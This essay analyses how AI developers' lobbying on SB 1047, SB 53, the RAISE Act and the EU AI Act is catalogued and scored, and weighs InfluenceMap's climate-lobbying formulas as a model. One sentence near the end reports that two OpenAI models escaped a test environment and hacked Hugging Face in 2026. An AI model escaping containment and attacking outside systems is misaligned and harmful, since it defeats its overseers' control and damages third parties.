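In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing. The advocacy record avoids this dispute because it has no numbers, but it is out of date, since Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53.

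### Artificial Guarantees

*Artificial Guarantees* is a catalogue by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Each entry has two lines, "What They Say" and "What They Do". There are four entries for Anthropic and five for OpenAI, including one duplicate. The page is undated, but its valuations of Anthropic ($18.4 billion) and OpenAI ($80 billion) are from 2024.

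Half of the eight distinct pairs concern lobbying. Three of these are about Anthropic in California:

- Dario Amodei said that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years, but Anthropic lobbied against the enforcement of safety standards.
- He said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but Anthropic lobbied for fines only after a catastrophe.
- He said that governments should create testing and auditing regimes, but Anthropic lobbied against the testing and auditing that California proposed.

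Only the pair on audits comes close to a contradiction, because a call for audits commits the speaker to a particular method of enforcement. The forecast of destruction and the statement about priorities don't, however odd the lobbying looks beside them. Even on audits, ControlAI leaves out part of Anthropic's position. In a letter to Newsom on the amended SB 1047, which still required audits, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company worried that badly run audits might miss the core safety questions, but thought the burden was probably manageable.

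The fourth lobbying pair contrasts OpenAI's professed support for regulation with its attempts to weaken EU rules. Two of the other OpenAI pairs compare statements with later statements instead of with actions. Under "What They Do", ControlAI lists Sam Altman's later, milder remarks about the dangers of AI, which may reflect a change in his views or in his message.

The "What They Say" line can be disputed too. According to ControlAI, Anthropic said it would not advance the state of the art, then released a model it advertised as better than its competitors'. Some early investors did understand the company to have made that promise, but some employees have since replied that it was never an explicit commitment, only a rough strategy at the time.

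### The dossier on Anthropic

That dispute takes up the opening chapter of a much longer dossier on Anthropic, posted on an online forum in late 2025. The dossier argues that the company is untrustworthy and urges employees to demand stronger governance. One chapter covers lobbying, and others cover corporate structure, severance agreements and changes to the company's safety policy.

The best-documented charge in the lobbying chapter concerns Amodei's own statements. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that the law should require tests and audits regularly during a model's training and should stop companies from releasing models that failed. In 2025, when he argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he wanted those laws to focus narrowly on transparency. This is a real change of position, because he made both statements himself, on the same subject and in specific terms.

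In its 2024 letter, Anthropic gave a partial defence. It wrote that safety methods were changing too fast for detailed rules, though such rules might make sense in two or three years, and that laws should meanwhile rely on flexible tools, such as outside auditors or stronger liability. This explains why the company preferred flexibility, but not why Amodei had asked for mandatory standards a year earlier, when the methods were even less mature.

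The author also accuses Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047 while appearing to support it. Max Tegmark of FLI made a similar accusation in 2024, calling the company's proposed amendments a cynical procedural move. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and remove approaches that could not adapt to a fast-moving technology. The available documents show that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill, but it is much harder to prove that the company intended to kill it. The author concedes that other developers behaved worse and that Anthropic's final letter did more good than silence would have, but credits the letter's benefit to pressure from the company's staff.

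The dossier's author and Anthropic disagree about how much of what the company requested was granted. By the author's count, the legislature granted five of Anthropic's nine requested amendments in full and three in part, and did not grant the request for more time to report incidents. In its letter, Anthropic described the result as halfway between its own version and the original. It listed three concerns as not addressed: the reporting deadline, identity checks on cloud customers and the scope of whistleblower protection. Readers can settle this disagreement by comparing the texts, but the dossier's claims about private meetings rely on unnamed sources and can't be checked this way.

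### Four facts, two coders

AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index differ on four facts that should be easy to establish. The Index's codes below appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), and the institute repeated them in July 2026.

| Fact | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SB 53 | Opposes | No public stance | Asked for a way around state rules; did not formally oppose the bill |
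| Meta on SB 53 | Favourable remark | No public stance | Favourable remark; no formal position |
| Anthropic on the final SB 1047 | Neutral | Cautious support | Favourable opinion; no request to sign |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | Criticism by its head of policy | N/A | Criticism by its head of policy; no formal position |

#### OpenAI on SB 53

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention the bill. He asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had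 already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to work with the federal government on testing, so it would have satisfied California's rules without doing anything new.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said that OpenAI was trying to "gut" the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company had opposed it and said that OpenAI had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon was answering for the company, which referred a reporter to one of his posts as its response to the wider dispute with Encode, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

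Kwon has a point about the formalities. OpenAI has formally stated its position on other bills. It put "OPPOSE" in the subject line of its letter on SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024) and "SUPPORT" in the subject line of a letter about a bill on children's use of chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). In its summary of positions on SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed five business groups as opposed, or opposed unless the bill changed, but OpenAI was not among them.

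Still, "opposes" is closer to the truth than "no public stance", though "sought an exemption" would be a more accurate code than either. Lehane wrote to the person who would sign or veto the bill, while its text could still change, and asked for something that would have removed most of its effect on OpenAI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* likewise described the proposal as a free pass to ignore California's rules.

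FLI's staff knew about the letter but wrongly filed it under preemption. Lehane was asking California to accept other rules voluntarily, not asking Congress to override the state. The staff seem to have worked from the company's announcement, because the warning they quote about "a patchwork of state rules" is in the post by OpenAI (2025), not in the letter. Both documents contain the request to treat developers as compliant, but FLI's entry omits it.

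#### Meta on SB 53

Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction", with areas for improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. This was a public comment on the bill, so "no public stance" is wrong. But he made it after the legislature had passed the bill, when praise carried little risk for Meta.

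FLI could also have coded Meta as hostile by counting trade associations' positions, as it did for Google. CCIA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and FLI's own entry on SB 315 lists Meta as a CCIA member. Meta's cell could thus hold a favourable remark, CCIA's opposition or both, and any of these would be easier to defend than leaving it empty.

#### Anthropic on the final SB 1047

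Both codes for Anthropic describe the same letter, dated 21 August 2024. A few weeks earlier, in a letter headed "Support If Amended", Anthropic had said it did not support the bill in its current form. In the August letter, written after the amendments, Amodei said that the benefits probably exceeded the costs but that the company was "not certain of this". He set out pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign. The subject line gave only the bill's number and its author's name. OpenAI's letter of the same date had "OPPOSE" in its subject line.

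Journalists mostly read Amodei's letter as an endorsement. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support". Stein-Perlman objected that someone who thinks a bill is barely better than nothing may reasonably prefer a veto and a better bill later. The dossier's author adds that support letters in Sacramento state their position in the subject line, as Anthropic's earlier letter did, so the governor's staff would not have counted this one as support.

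"Neutral" is therefore the right label in a table of formal positions, and "cautious support" in a summary of opinions. The letter is somewhat more favourable than "neutral" suggests, since Amodei also doubted that Congress would act in time and called the cost of compliance feasible for companies like his. A coder who wants a single label could write "favourable, no formal position".

#### Anthropic on the RAISE Act

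In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, criticised New York's RAISE Act on social media. He wrote that the state might impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, putting smaller companies at risk. A defender of the bill replied that it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, and that courts rarely impose maximum fines for small breaches. The spending threshold makes Clark's argument about smaller companies look weak.

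For coding, it matters more that he made the argument. FLI entered "N/A", which would be correct if only formal company positions counted. But FLI credited xAI with a single post by Elon Musk under SB 1047. A post by the person in charge of a company's policy is at least as good evidence of its position as a post by its chief executive. AI Lab Watch's code is better, as long as nobody shortens it to "Anthropic opposed the RAISE Act".

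### Which evidence counts, and for how long

The four disagreements arise because neither coder published a rule for what counts as a position, not because either relied on a secret document. FLI counts a post by Musk and a remark about the AI Act by Mistral's Arthur Mensch, but not Clark's post or Cullinan's comment. Stein-Perlman counts almost everything but summarizes it so briefly that a request for an exemption becomes "opposes". FLI also uses both "N/A" and "no public stance" for missing positions without explaining the difference, and gives OpenAI and xAI different labels on the RAISE Act.

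Coders would avoid much of this trouble if, before choosing a label, they recorded who spoke, when, in what form and what they asked for. Readers who distrust social media posts could then ignore them, and those who think only requests to lawmakers matter could keep Lehane's letter and drop Cullinan's remark.

Dates matter most when a company changes its position. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen the law. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the law had not required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, and to better protect the whole development process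 against cyberattacks. Calvin welcomed the proposal but found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

If a catalogue records only the latest position, a company can fight a bill until it passes, endorse it the next day and show no record of opposition. But a company gains nothing by changing its mind if its earlier opposition counts forever. The fairest solution is to keep both entries and give more weight to positions taken while lawmakers could still change the outcome. By that standard, OpenAI's belated support for SB 53 deserves very little weight. Its 2026 request deserves more, because it would add duties that the company doesn't yet have.

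That request may also serve OpenAI's interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on the "moat" that expensive safeguards could create against smaller competitors. Kimura thinks the safeguards may still be necessary. A catalogue has one advantage over labels such as "sincere" or "cynical" because it can record the request without settling the motive.

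### No column for matches

*Artificial Guarantees* and the dossier were both compiled by looking for contradictions, a weakness that better coding wouldn't fix. If one company acted against four of its 40 checkable statements about regulation and another acted against four of its five, a list of broken promises would show four entries for each, even though the first company kept its word 90% of the time and the second 20%.

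The format of lists like ControlAI's leaves out cases where a developer's actions match its statements, such as Anthropic's record on transparency. In its 2024 letter, the company said that any law on frontier AI should make developers' safety practices visible to the public. SB 53 does this, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Anthropic is the only developer among the supporters listed in the committee's summary of positions.

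Like consistency scores, lists of contradictions favour companies that say little about risk, because they provide few quotations for the "What They Say" line.

Choosing which events to cover in advance reduces the problem. Because Stein-Perlman sorted his record by law, his entry on SB 53 includes Anthropic's support and Meta's positive comments as well as OpenAI's letter, and his entry on SB 1047 includes Musk's endorsement. He still decided which laws to cover, and he left out most state AI bills unrelated to catastrophic risk.

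## LobbyMap: a formula from climate policy for scoring a company's associations

Readers of a catalogue have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a letter to a governor, a remark to a journalist or membership of a hostile association. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, uses a formula to weigh such evidence for climate policy. Its LobbyMap platform dates from 2015 and now covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Data*. Analysts ask the same questions about every company, search the same types of source and score each piece of evidence on the same scale. They rate associations in the same way, and an association's score affects its members' ratings.

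Raters of AI companies have no rule like LobbyMap's for associations. FLI lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 only under Google. Under LobbyMap's rule, TechNet's score would also count toward the scores of its members OpenAI and Anthropic, in proportion to how closely each was tied to it.

The formulas below come from an older InfluenceMap scoring page, which gives most of the arithmetic with invented examples. InfluenceMap may have changed the formulas since. Its current methodology, with figures from September 2024, explains the scoring rules in far more detail but doesn't include the formulas.

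| | Older scoring page | Current methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 12 questions, 8 types of source | 13 questions, 7 types of source |
| Marks for exceptional acts | Red and blue cells | Flags and stars |
| Company's own score | Simplified example with equal weights | Weights for source, question, importance and age |
| Association's influence | 1 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Score for associations | Worked example | List of the inputs |
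| Combined rating | Formula with a weight, W | No formula |
| Performance bands | "20", though the list has 16 | 16 |

### From a document to an organisation score

Analysts using InfluenceMap's current method fill in a grid of 13 questions and seven types of source for each company. Four questions cover general attitudes, such as whether the company accepts the need for climate regulation. Seven cover particular policies, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy. The last two cover how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its associations, so the result partly measures disclosure. The sources are the company's websites, social media, answers to a climate survey run for investors, submissions to governments, news reports, statements by senior managers, and financial filings.

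Analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 to +2. If a government has made a specific proposal, they measure the company's position against it. The right-hand column below applies that scale to AI cases described earlier, with the bill as the benchmark. The scores in that column are illustrations, not InfluenceMap's own.

| Score | Position on the proposal | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
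| +2 | Strong support, or a request that would strengthen the policy | OpenAI's 2026 request to add duties to SB 53 |
| +1 | General support | Meta's remark that SB 53 was a step in the right direction |
| 0 | Unclear | Google's wish for flexible policies with appropriate safeguards |
| −1 | Unsupportive, or support with major conditions that would weaken the policy | OpenAI's 2025 letter asking for a way to comply with state rules through other frameworks |
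| −2 | Opposition | OpenAI's "OPPOSE" letter on SB 1047 |

The −1 category fits OpenAI's 2025 letter better than either "opposes" or "no public stance", the labels that AI Lab Watch and FLI chose.

*Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) uses InfluenceMap's data and prints several passages with their scores. A passage in which Dell promised to be a public advocate for the potential of climate policy scored 0. One in which the coal company Peabody supported a federal rule on power plant emissions as a replacement for the Clean Power Plan scored −2, even though it endorsed a regulation. An AI developer that endorsed a weak federal standard as a replacement for state laws might get the same score.

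The analysts also rate the importance of each item from 0 to 10, to distinguish a detailed submission from a passing remark. Submissions to governments and statements by senior managers carry the most weight, and questions about particular policies count for more than general ones. Evidence loses most of its weight after three years and is dropped after five. OpenAI's August 2024 letter against SB 1047 would lose most of its weight in 2027 and stop counting in 2029. This is a reasonable compromise between counting opposition forever and counting only the latest position, but it ignores whether lawmakers could still change the bill when the company spoke.

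If the analysts find nothing for a cell, they spread its weight over the other cells for the same question, so missing evidence neither raises nor lowers the score. This is fairer than grading a blank entry, but when a company lobbies in private, its cell for government submissions stays empty and its website and social media count for more. *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Morio and Manning, 2023) collected more than 10,000 documents from LobbyMap and found that company websites were the most common source. The scores leaned positive, which Morio and Manning thought might reflect companies' wish to look good.

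The grid gives each organisation a score from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). InfluenceMap reads a score above 75 as broad support, 50 to 75 as mixed and below 50 as increasing misalignment. InfluenceMap's *About our Scores* describes opposition as "material and significant" when the score is below 25.

It is less clear how InfluenceMap converts the cell scores into a percentage. An example on its older page has a company with 93 usable cells whose scores add up to 71. The maximum is 93 × 2 = 186, so the nominal organisation score is 71/186, or 38%. But this calculation gives 0% to a company with a neutral record and a negative score to one that opposes climate policy, which doesn't match a scale on which 0 means full opposition. If −2 were converted to 0 and +2 to 100, the same company would get 69%, which would suggest a mixed but fairly supportive record rather than misalignment.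 InfluenceMap presumably makes some such conversion now, and anyone copying the method would need to know which one.

#### How much a company lobbies

Engagement intensity is a separate measure of how active a company is, whichever side it takes. InfluenceMap adds up the evidence in every cell, giving extra weight to the most important sources and questions. A result above 12 out of 100 means active engagement, and one above 25 means highly active or strategic engagement. InfluenceMap gives no organisation score to a company whose result is below 5.

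FLI's index doesn't have this measure or a threshold for withholding a grade. Z.ai's entry is blank, and an unexplained judgment about it contributed to a D. Under LobbyMap's rule, Z.ai would instead get an "n/a" for its own lobbying.

Engagement intensity still misses much of what matters in AI. In 2024, InfluenceMap was considering adding official lobbying disclosures to its sources but had not yet done so, and its list does not include campaign finance records. A developer's funding of a super PAC would enter the grid only through news reports or the company's own statements.

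### Scoring the associations

InfluenceMap uses the same grid to give every association an organisation score. It then rates two more things, starting with the strength of the tie between the company and the association, from 1 to 10. The tie is stronger if the association has few members, if the company sits on its board or a key committee, or if one of the company's senior executives chairs it. The tie is weaker if the company publicly disagrees with the association on climate policy. On the older page, a member of the executive committee of a 2,000-member association gets an 8 and an ordinary member a 3. InfluenceMap does not list dues as a factor, presumably because companies seldom publish them.

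The second rating is the association's influence in its own jurisdiction. InfluenceMap estimates it by asking businesspeople, officials and civil society groups, and by considering the association's size and the industries it represents.

A company's relationship score is the weighted average of its associations' scores:

relationship score = sum of (association score × tie × influence) ÷ sum of (tie × influence)

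The older page has an example with six associations. The last two columns here show the products that the formula needs.

| Association | Score | Tie | Influence | Tie × influence | Score × tie × influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 | 18.0 |
| R2 | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| R3 | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 | 28.8 |
| R4 | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 |
| R5 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| R6 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
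| Total | | | | 213 | 103.3 |

The relationship score is 103.3/213 = 48.5%, which InfluenceMap reports as 48%. This final figure follows from the formula, but the sub-totals in InfluenceMap's table don't.

R3 provides a third of the total weight because the company is closely involved in it. R6 is one of the two most influential groups but provides less than 5%, because the company is barely involved in it. This weighting seems right if the aim is to measure responsibility, since a company on the board of a mid-sized association probably has more say in its lobbying than one of 2,000 ordinary members of a very large one.

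The relationship score covers a company's memberships worldwide, according to InfluenceMap's Brazilian site, but only in associations InfluenceMap has assessed. Associations have no relationship score, so their rating depends only on their own lobbying.

### The combined rating

For a company, the older page combines the two scores as follows:

overall rating = organisation score × (1 − W) + relationship score × W

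W is the associations' share of the rating, between 0 and 1. InfluenceMap calculates it separately for each company from the strength of its ties to associations, their influence and the number of relationships, so that a handful of memberships doesn't have an undue effect. The page doesn't give the algorithm or a typical value, so an outsider with all the other figures still couldn't reproduce the rating.

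The rating places the company in one of 16 performance bands, which run in five-point steps from A+ (95 to 100) to E− (25 to 30), with everything below 25 in F. Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to cut emissions, marks A+ to B as green, B− to D+ as amber, and D to F as red (InfluenceMap, 2024). The same scheme separately scores how well companies review their own associations.

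### An invented AI developer

Suppose a developer supports most AI safety bills in its own lobbying and has an organisation score of 80. It is an ordinary member of a large technology association that opposes nearly all of these bills. It also sits on the executive committee of a state business group that opposes most of them, and it helped found a small coalition that supports them.

| Association | Score | Tie | Influence | Tie × influence | Score × tie × influence |
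|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology association | 20 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 540 |
| State business group | 30 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Safety coalition | 85 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 2,295 |
| Total | | | | 94 | 4,035 |

The relationship score is 4,035/94 = 42.9. If the weight on relationships, W, is 0.2, the overall rating is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 42.9 = 72.6, a B−. If W is 0.5, the rating is 61.5, a C, which is 11 points lower on the same evidence. The developer's light would be green up to a W of about 0.13, amber from there to 0.8, and red above 0.8.

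Suppose the developer gives up its committee seat at the state business group but stays on as an ordinary member, which lowers the strength of its tie from 8 to 3. The relationship score rises from 42.9 to 47.6. With the same two values of W, the overall rating rises to 73.5 or 63.8, and the developer stays in the same band. A public statement of disagreement would also raise the scores, though InfluenceMap doesn't say by how many points it weakens a tie.

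Leaving the business group would raise the relationship score to 52.5. But the developer could get almost the same result, 52.3, by keeping all three memberships and joining a second safety coalition just like the first, while still paying both hostile associations. Because the formula takes an average, it measures which way a company's associations lean, not how much hostile lobbying the company helps pay for. A company with five memberships in associations that score 30 therefore gets the same relationship score as a company with one such membership.

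W might limit this kind of dilution, because it depends partly on the number of relationships. If joining the second coalition raised W from 0.2 to more than about 0.27, the developer's overall rating would fall, since 52.3 is still far below its own score of 80. It would be odd for a company's rating to fall because it joined a group that supports safety rules. A rater of AI companies could avoid both problems by listing each company's most hostile close association next to the average. InfluenceMap partly does this by showing every tie, with its strength, on the company's profile.

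The formula would be easy to apply to real AI developers, but the inputs would be harder to find. Google's list of memberships doesn't show board seats, so a rater would have to look for them on the associations' websites. There is also much less evidence to average. InfluenceMap may have several hundred scored items on one company, while FLI's staff write a sentence or two about each of a few laws. On a scale from 0 to 100, changing one item from −2 to +2 moves a score by half a point if there are 200 equally weighted items, but by ten points, or two bands, if there are ten. With so few items, a single disputed letter, such as Anthropic's on the final SB 1047, could decide a company's grade.

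The formula also assumes that members bear some responsibility for what their association does. The tie rating only adjusts how much responsibility each member bears. Researchers have to use evidence on particular AI bills to test whether the assumption is sound.

### Tests of the scores

InfluenceMap designed its system to give results that are "identical and replicable regardless of who engages in the scoring process". Testing this means having two analysts score the same documents separately and counting how often they agree. Morio and Manning noted that nobody had done this for the data they used. They also wrote that the specific process behind the scores was unknown and might contain biases they couldn't see. The missing test is a serious gap because the method relies on many small judgments, such as whether a condition attached to a company's support is "major".

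Experiments with software give a rough idea of how hard the judgments are. Kolli and colleagues gave a small open language model the passages that InfluenceMap's analysts had selected and asked it for the score. It matched the analysts exactly in 34.5% of cases. In 67.3% it got the direction right and was no more than one point off. When it had to find the passages itself, exact matches fell to between 27% and 31%. These figures don't measure the analysts' accuracy, and the model was weak, so a current one would probably do better. Kolli and colleagues concluded that the work needs human experts, though they also called InfluenceMap's manual process "susceptible to human error".

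In Morio and Manning's experiments, one of the best model's most frequent mistakes was to label a passage "supporting" when the analysts had recorded no position or a mixed one. Much of what AI developers say about regulation is ambiguous in the same way, so a rater would need a firm rule for remarks like "smart regulation" before scoring any of them.

Better support for LobbyMap comes from *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026), which measured climate lobbying by a different method. The researchers started with 288,596 federal lobbying reports by US-listed companies, about a tenth of which mentioned climate topics or bills. Companies rarely state a position in these reports, so the researchers inferred it from the political donations of the companies' executives and hired lobbyists. They classified reports linked to people who gave mainly to Republicans as opposing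 climate policy, and reports linked to Democratic donors as supporting it. The results were "consistently aligned" with InfluenceMap's assessments.

Two methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to agree by accident, so LobbyMap is probably right about the general direction of companies' lobbying. The agreement is weaker support for the relationship score, because Leippold and colleagues left associations out of their main tests. Estimating association spending takes many more assumptions, although including it didn't change their results. Their shortcut would also be risky for AI, because it relies on Republicans and Democrats having voted very differently on climate for years, and AI safety bills have no comparable record.

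LobbyMap can also miss evidence. *Detecting Greenwashing*, a 2025 survey of software for spotting misleading environmental claims, says the LobbyMap site was never meant to be exhaustive. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't track private meetings and undisclosed payments. But it publishes the quotation, the source and the analyst's comment behind each score, and companies can object online at any time. This openness would be even more important for a rating of AI developers based on few data points.

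### The missing benchmark

InfluenceMap can score a company's letter because climate policy has benchmarks to compare it with. It compares general positions with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and positions on a specific policy with the government's proposal. The IPCC, a UN body with 195 member governments, assesses the research on how to meet the goal for limiting global warming that governments set in the Paris Agreement. Its 2022 report on cutting emissions drew on more than 1,500 scenarios.

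InfluenceMap calls this approach "policy neutral", meaning that its staff don't decide which policies are good. The claim is somewhat too strong, since InfluenceMap chose the goal and favours the IPCC findings that go with the deepest cuts in emissions. Companies and associations that reject the benchmark can't expect to score well. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, a guide from a nonprofit consultancy that advises companies, warns that a company that disagrees with the IPCC's policy conclusions may be able to do little about its rating. An archived InfluenceMap page lists a 2020 Financial Times story in which Keidanren, Japan's main business lobby, denied sabotaging climate policy. Its director Masami Hasegawa said that decarbonisation was not the only goal that mattered.

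Both are reasonable objections about what a low score means, but neither shows that InfluenceMap has misread anyone's position. A reader who shares Keidanren's priorities can still use LobbyMap to learn who is lobbying for what.

The same objections would be much stronger in AI, where no benchmark has comparable standing. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI the way they agreed on a temperature goal. Researchers also can't estimate how much risk a yearly audit would remove, whereas climate modellers can estimate the effect of closing coal plants. The closest equivalent to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in 2025. It reviews the evidence on capabilities and risks but doesn't recommend particular laws.

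InfluenceMap has already extended its method to companies' claims about nature, as Morio and Manning note, but that field has an intergovernmental science panel to supply a benchmark. The financial sector is a more encouraging precedent for AI. InfluenceMap took its questions on climate finance from a UN Environment Programme report and an EU expert group, then refined them with specialists. Expert reports could supply the questions for an AI grid in the same way. However, InfluenceMap still judges the answers on finance against the Paris goal, and there is no equivalent goal for AI.

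#### Which text could serve instead?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one possible benchmark. It has official backing, covers the relevant companies, and is detailed enough to show when a lobbying position contradicts it. But it is a voluntary guide to a European law, and American associations could fairly ask why it should define good conduct in Illinois. Campaigners against superintelligence, such as ControlAI, would find it far too weak.

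The choice of benchmark could also reverse the score of a single document, such as the 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked California to accept signing the code as compliance with state rules. The letter should score −1 against California's bill, which OpenAI's request would weaken, but might score +1 against the code, which OpenAI was urging another government to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 100, those scores are 25 and 75.

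Enacted state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are another possible benchmark. They are specific and similar to one another, and elected legislatures passed them, but they fail one of InfluenceMap's tests. InfluenceMap uses a government's proposal as a benchmark only if the text is close to the original intent and companies have not already influenced it significantly. Otherwise an industry could weaken a bill, support what was left and earn a high score. The final RAISE Act, for example, no longer bans releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act too weak for a benchmark, while CCIA and NetChoice would call SB 315 too strict.

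Under InfluenceMap's rule, a rater would score companies against each bill as its sponsor first wrote it. Anthropic's letter of August 2024 was mildly favourable to the amended SB 1047, which might earn a +1. Against the original bill, the same letter fits a −1, because the company had supported only a weaker version. The original text is the better benchmark for detecting companies that water down bills. But a rater who uses it has to treat every amendment as harmful, including those that fix a drafting mistake, and has to take as the standard one state senator's first draft, which no legislature has approved. In climate policy, the proposals that InfluenceMap uses come from public bodies with a mandate to meet a national emissions target.

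Governments also disagree with one another. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and its governor vetoed it, so a company that opposed the bill disagreed with the legislature but agreed with the governor. A federal measure to override state AI laws creates the same problem on a larger scale. When a government abandons the Paris Agreement, as InfluenceMap judged the US Environmental Protection Agency to have done by November 2019, InfluenceMap stops using that government's proposals and relies on the IPCC instead. A rater of AI companies would have no equivalent to the IPCC.

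#### Working without an agreed standard

Researchers could measure companies against their own promises. InfluenceMap has done something similar by comparing its scores with companies' climate pledges. According to Keating's *Most corporates lobbying against pledged climate goals, InfluenceMap warns*, more than half of the world's largest companies had made commitments at odds with their lobbying. This comparison gives evidence of whether a company's lobbying matches its pledges, which a support score alone does not. But a net-zero target is easier to compare with a lobbying letter than a general call for AI regulation is.

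Another option is to map who is connected to whom, which requires no view on what a good rule looks like. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) presented an "AI Influence Map" of the companies, lobbying firms and others trying to shape AI rules.

A rater who wants scores could publish several and name each after its benchmark, such as "support for SB 1047 as introduced" or "support for SB 53 as enacted". Associations would also need a separate score for each benchmark, because the relationship formula passes any bias in an association's score on to every member. A developer would find it hard to blame the choice of benchmark if it scored badly on all of them, but it would have good reason to object to a single letter grade if its score moved from 25 to 75 depending on the benchmark.

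## Direct lobbying on the EU AI Act and SB 1047

When a developer writes to lawmakers in its own name, the views in the letter can be clearly attributed to that developer. Such documents are public for two pieces of legislation. OpenAI gave EU officials a paper on the AI Act in 2022, and several developers wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047 in 2024.

### What OpenAI asked the EU for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". A month later, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had been asking European officials for lighter rules. TIME had used freedom of information requests to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to the Commission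 and the Council in September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT.

In 2022 the AI Act was still a draft, and some proposed amendments would have put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, in its "high-risk" class. That class carries mandatory safeguards and legal liabilities, as Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Summary*, explains. OpenAI made four main requests in its paper:

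| Draft rule in 2022 | OpenAI's request | The law as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system escapes the high-risk rules if its provider forbids high-risk uses, unless the provider has reason to expect misuse | Delete the "unless" clause; require regular checks for misuse and reasonable countermeasures instead | Has separate duties for general-purpose models instead |
| Systems that produce text passing for human writing, or realistic fake audio or video, are high-risk | Drop this and rely on the duty to disclose AI-generated content | Doesn't class them as high-risk for this reason; keeps disclosure duties |
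| A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification" | Exempt changes made for safety | Has no general exemption for safety fixes, but exempts changes planned in the original assessment |
| AI for recruiting staff and assessing students is high-risk | Cover only systems that affect a person's opportunities, not ones that draft job descriptions or test questions | Keeps both categories, with an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |

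OpenAI's request about misuse addressed a real flaw in the draft. A company that studied how people might misuse its system would have had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, and would have lost an exemption that a less careful company could keep. People can misuse any general-purpose system, so the clause would probably have made nearly all of them high-risk, though its supporters may have wanted that. OpenAI's replacement would have let a provider keep the exemption by doing its own checks, and didn't require anyone outside the company to review them.

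Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI's message was "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted about its safety practices but refused to let the EU make them a legal minimum. That criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI's wording on misuse would have turned two of those practices into legal conditions. OpenAI also wanted the EU to be able to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list quickly. Still, most of its requests would have narrowed the draft and would have to count against it in a support score.

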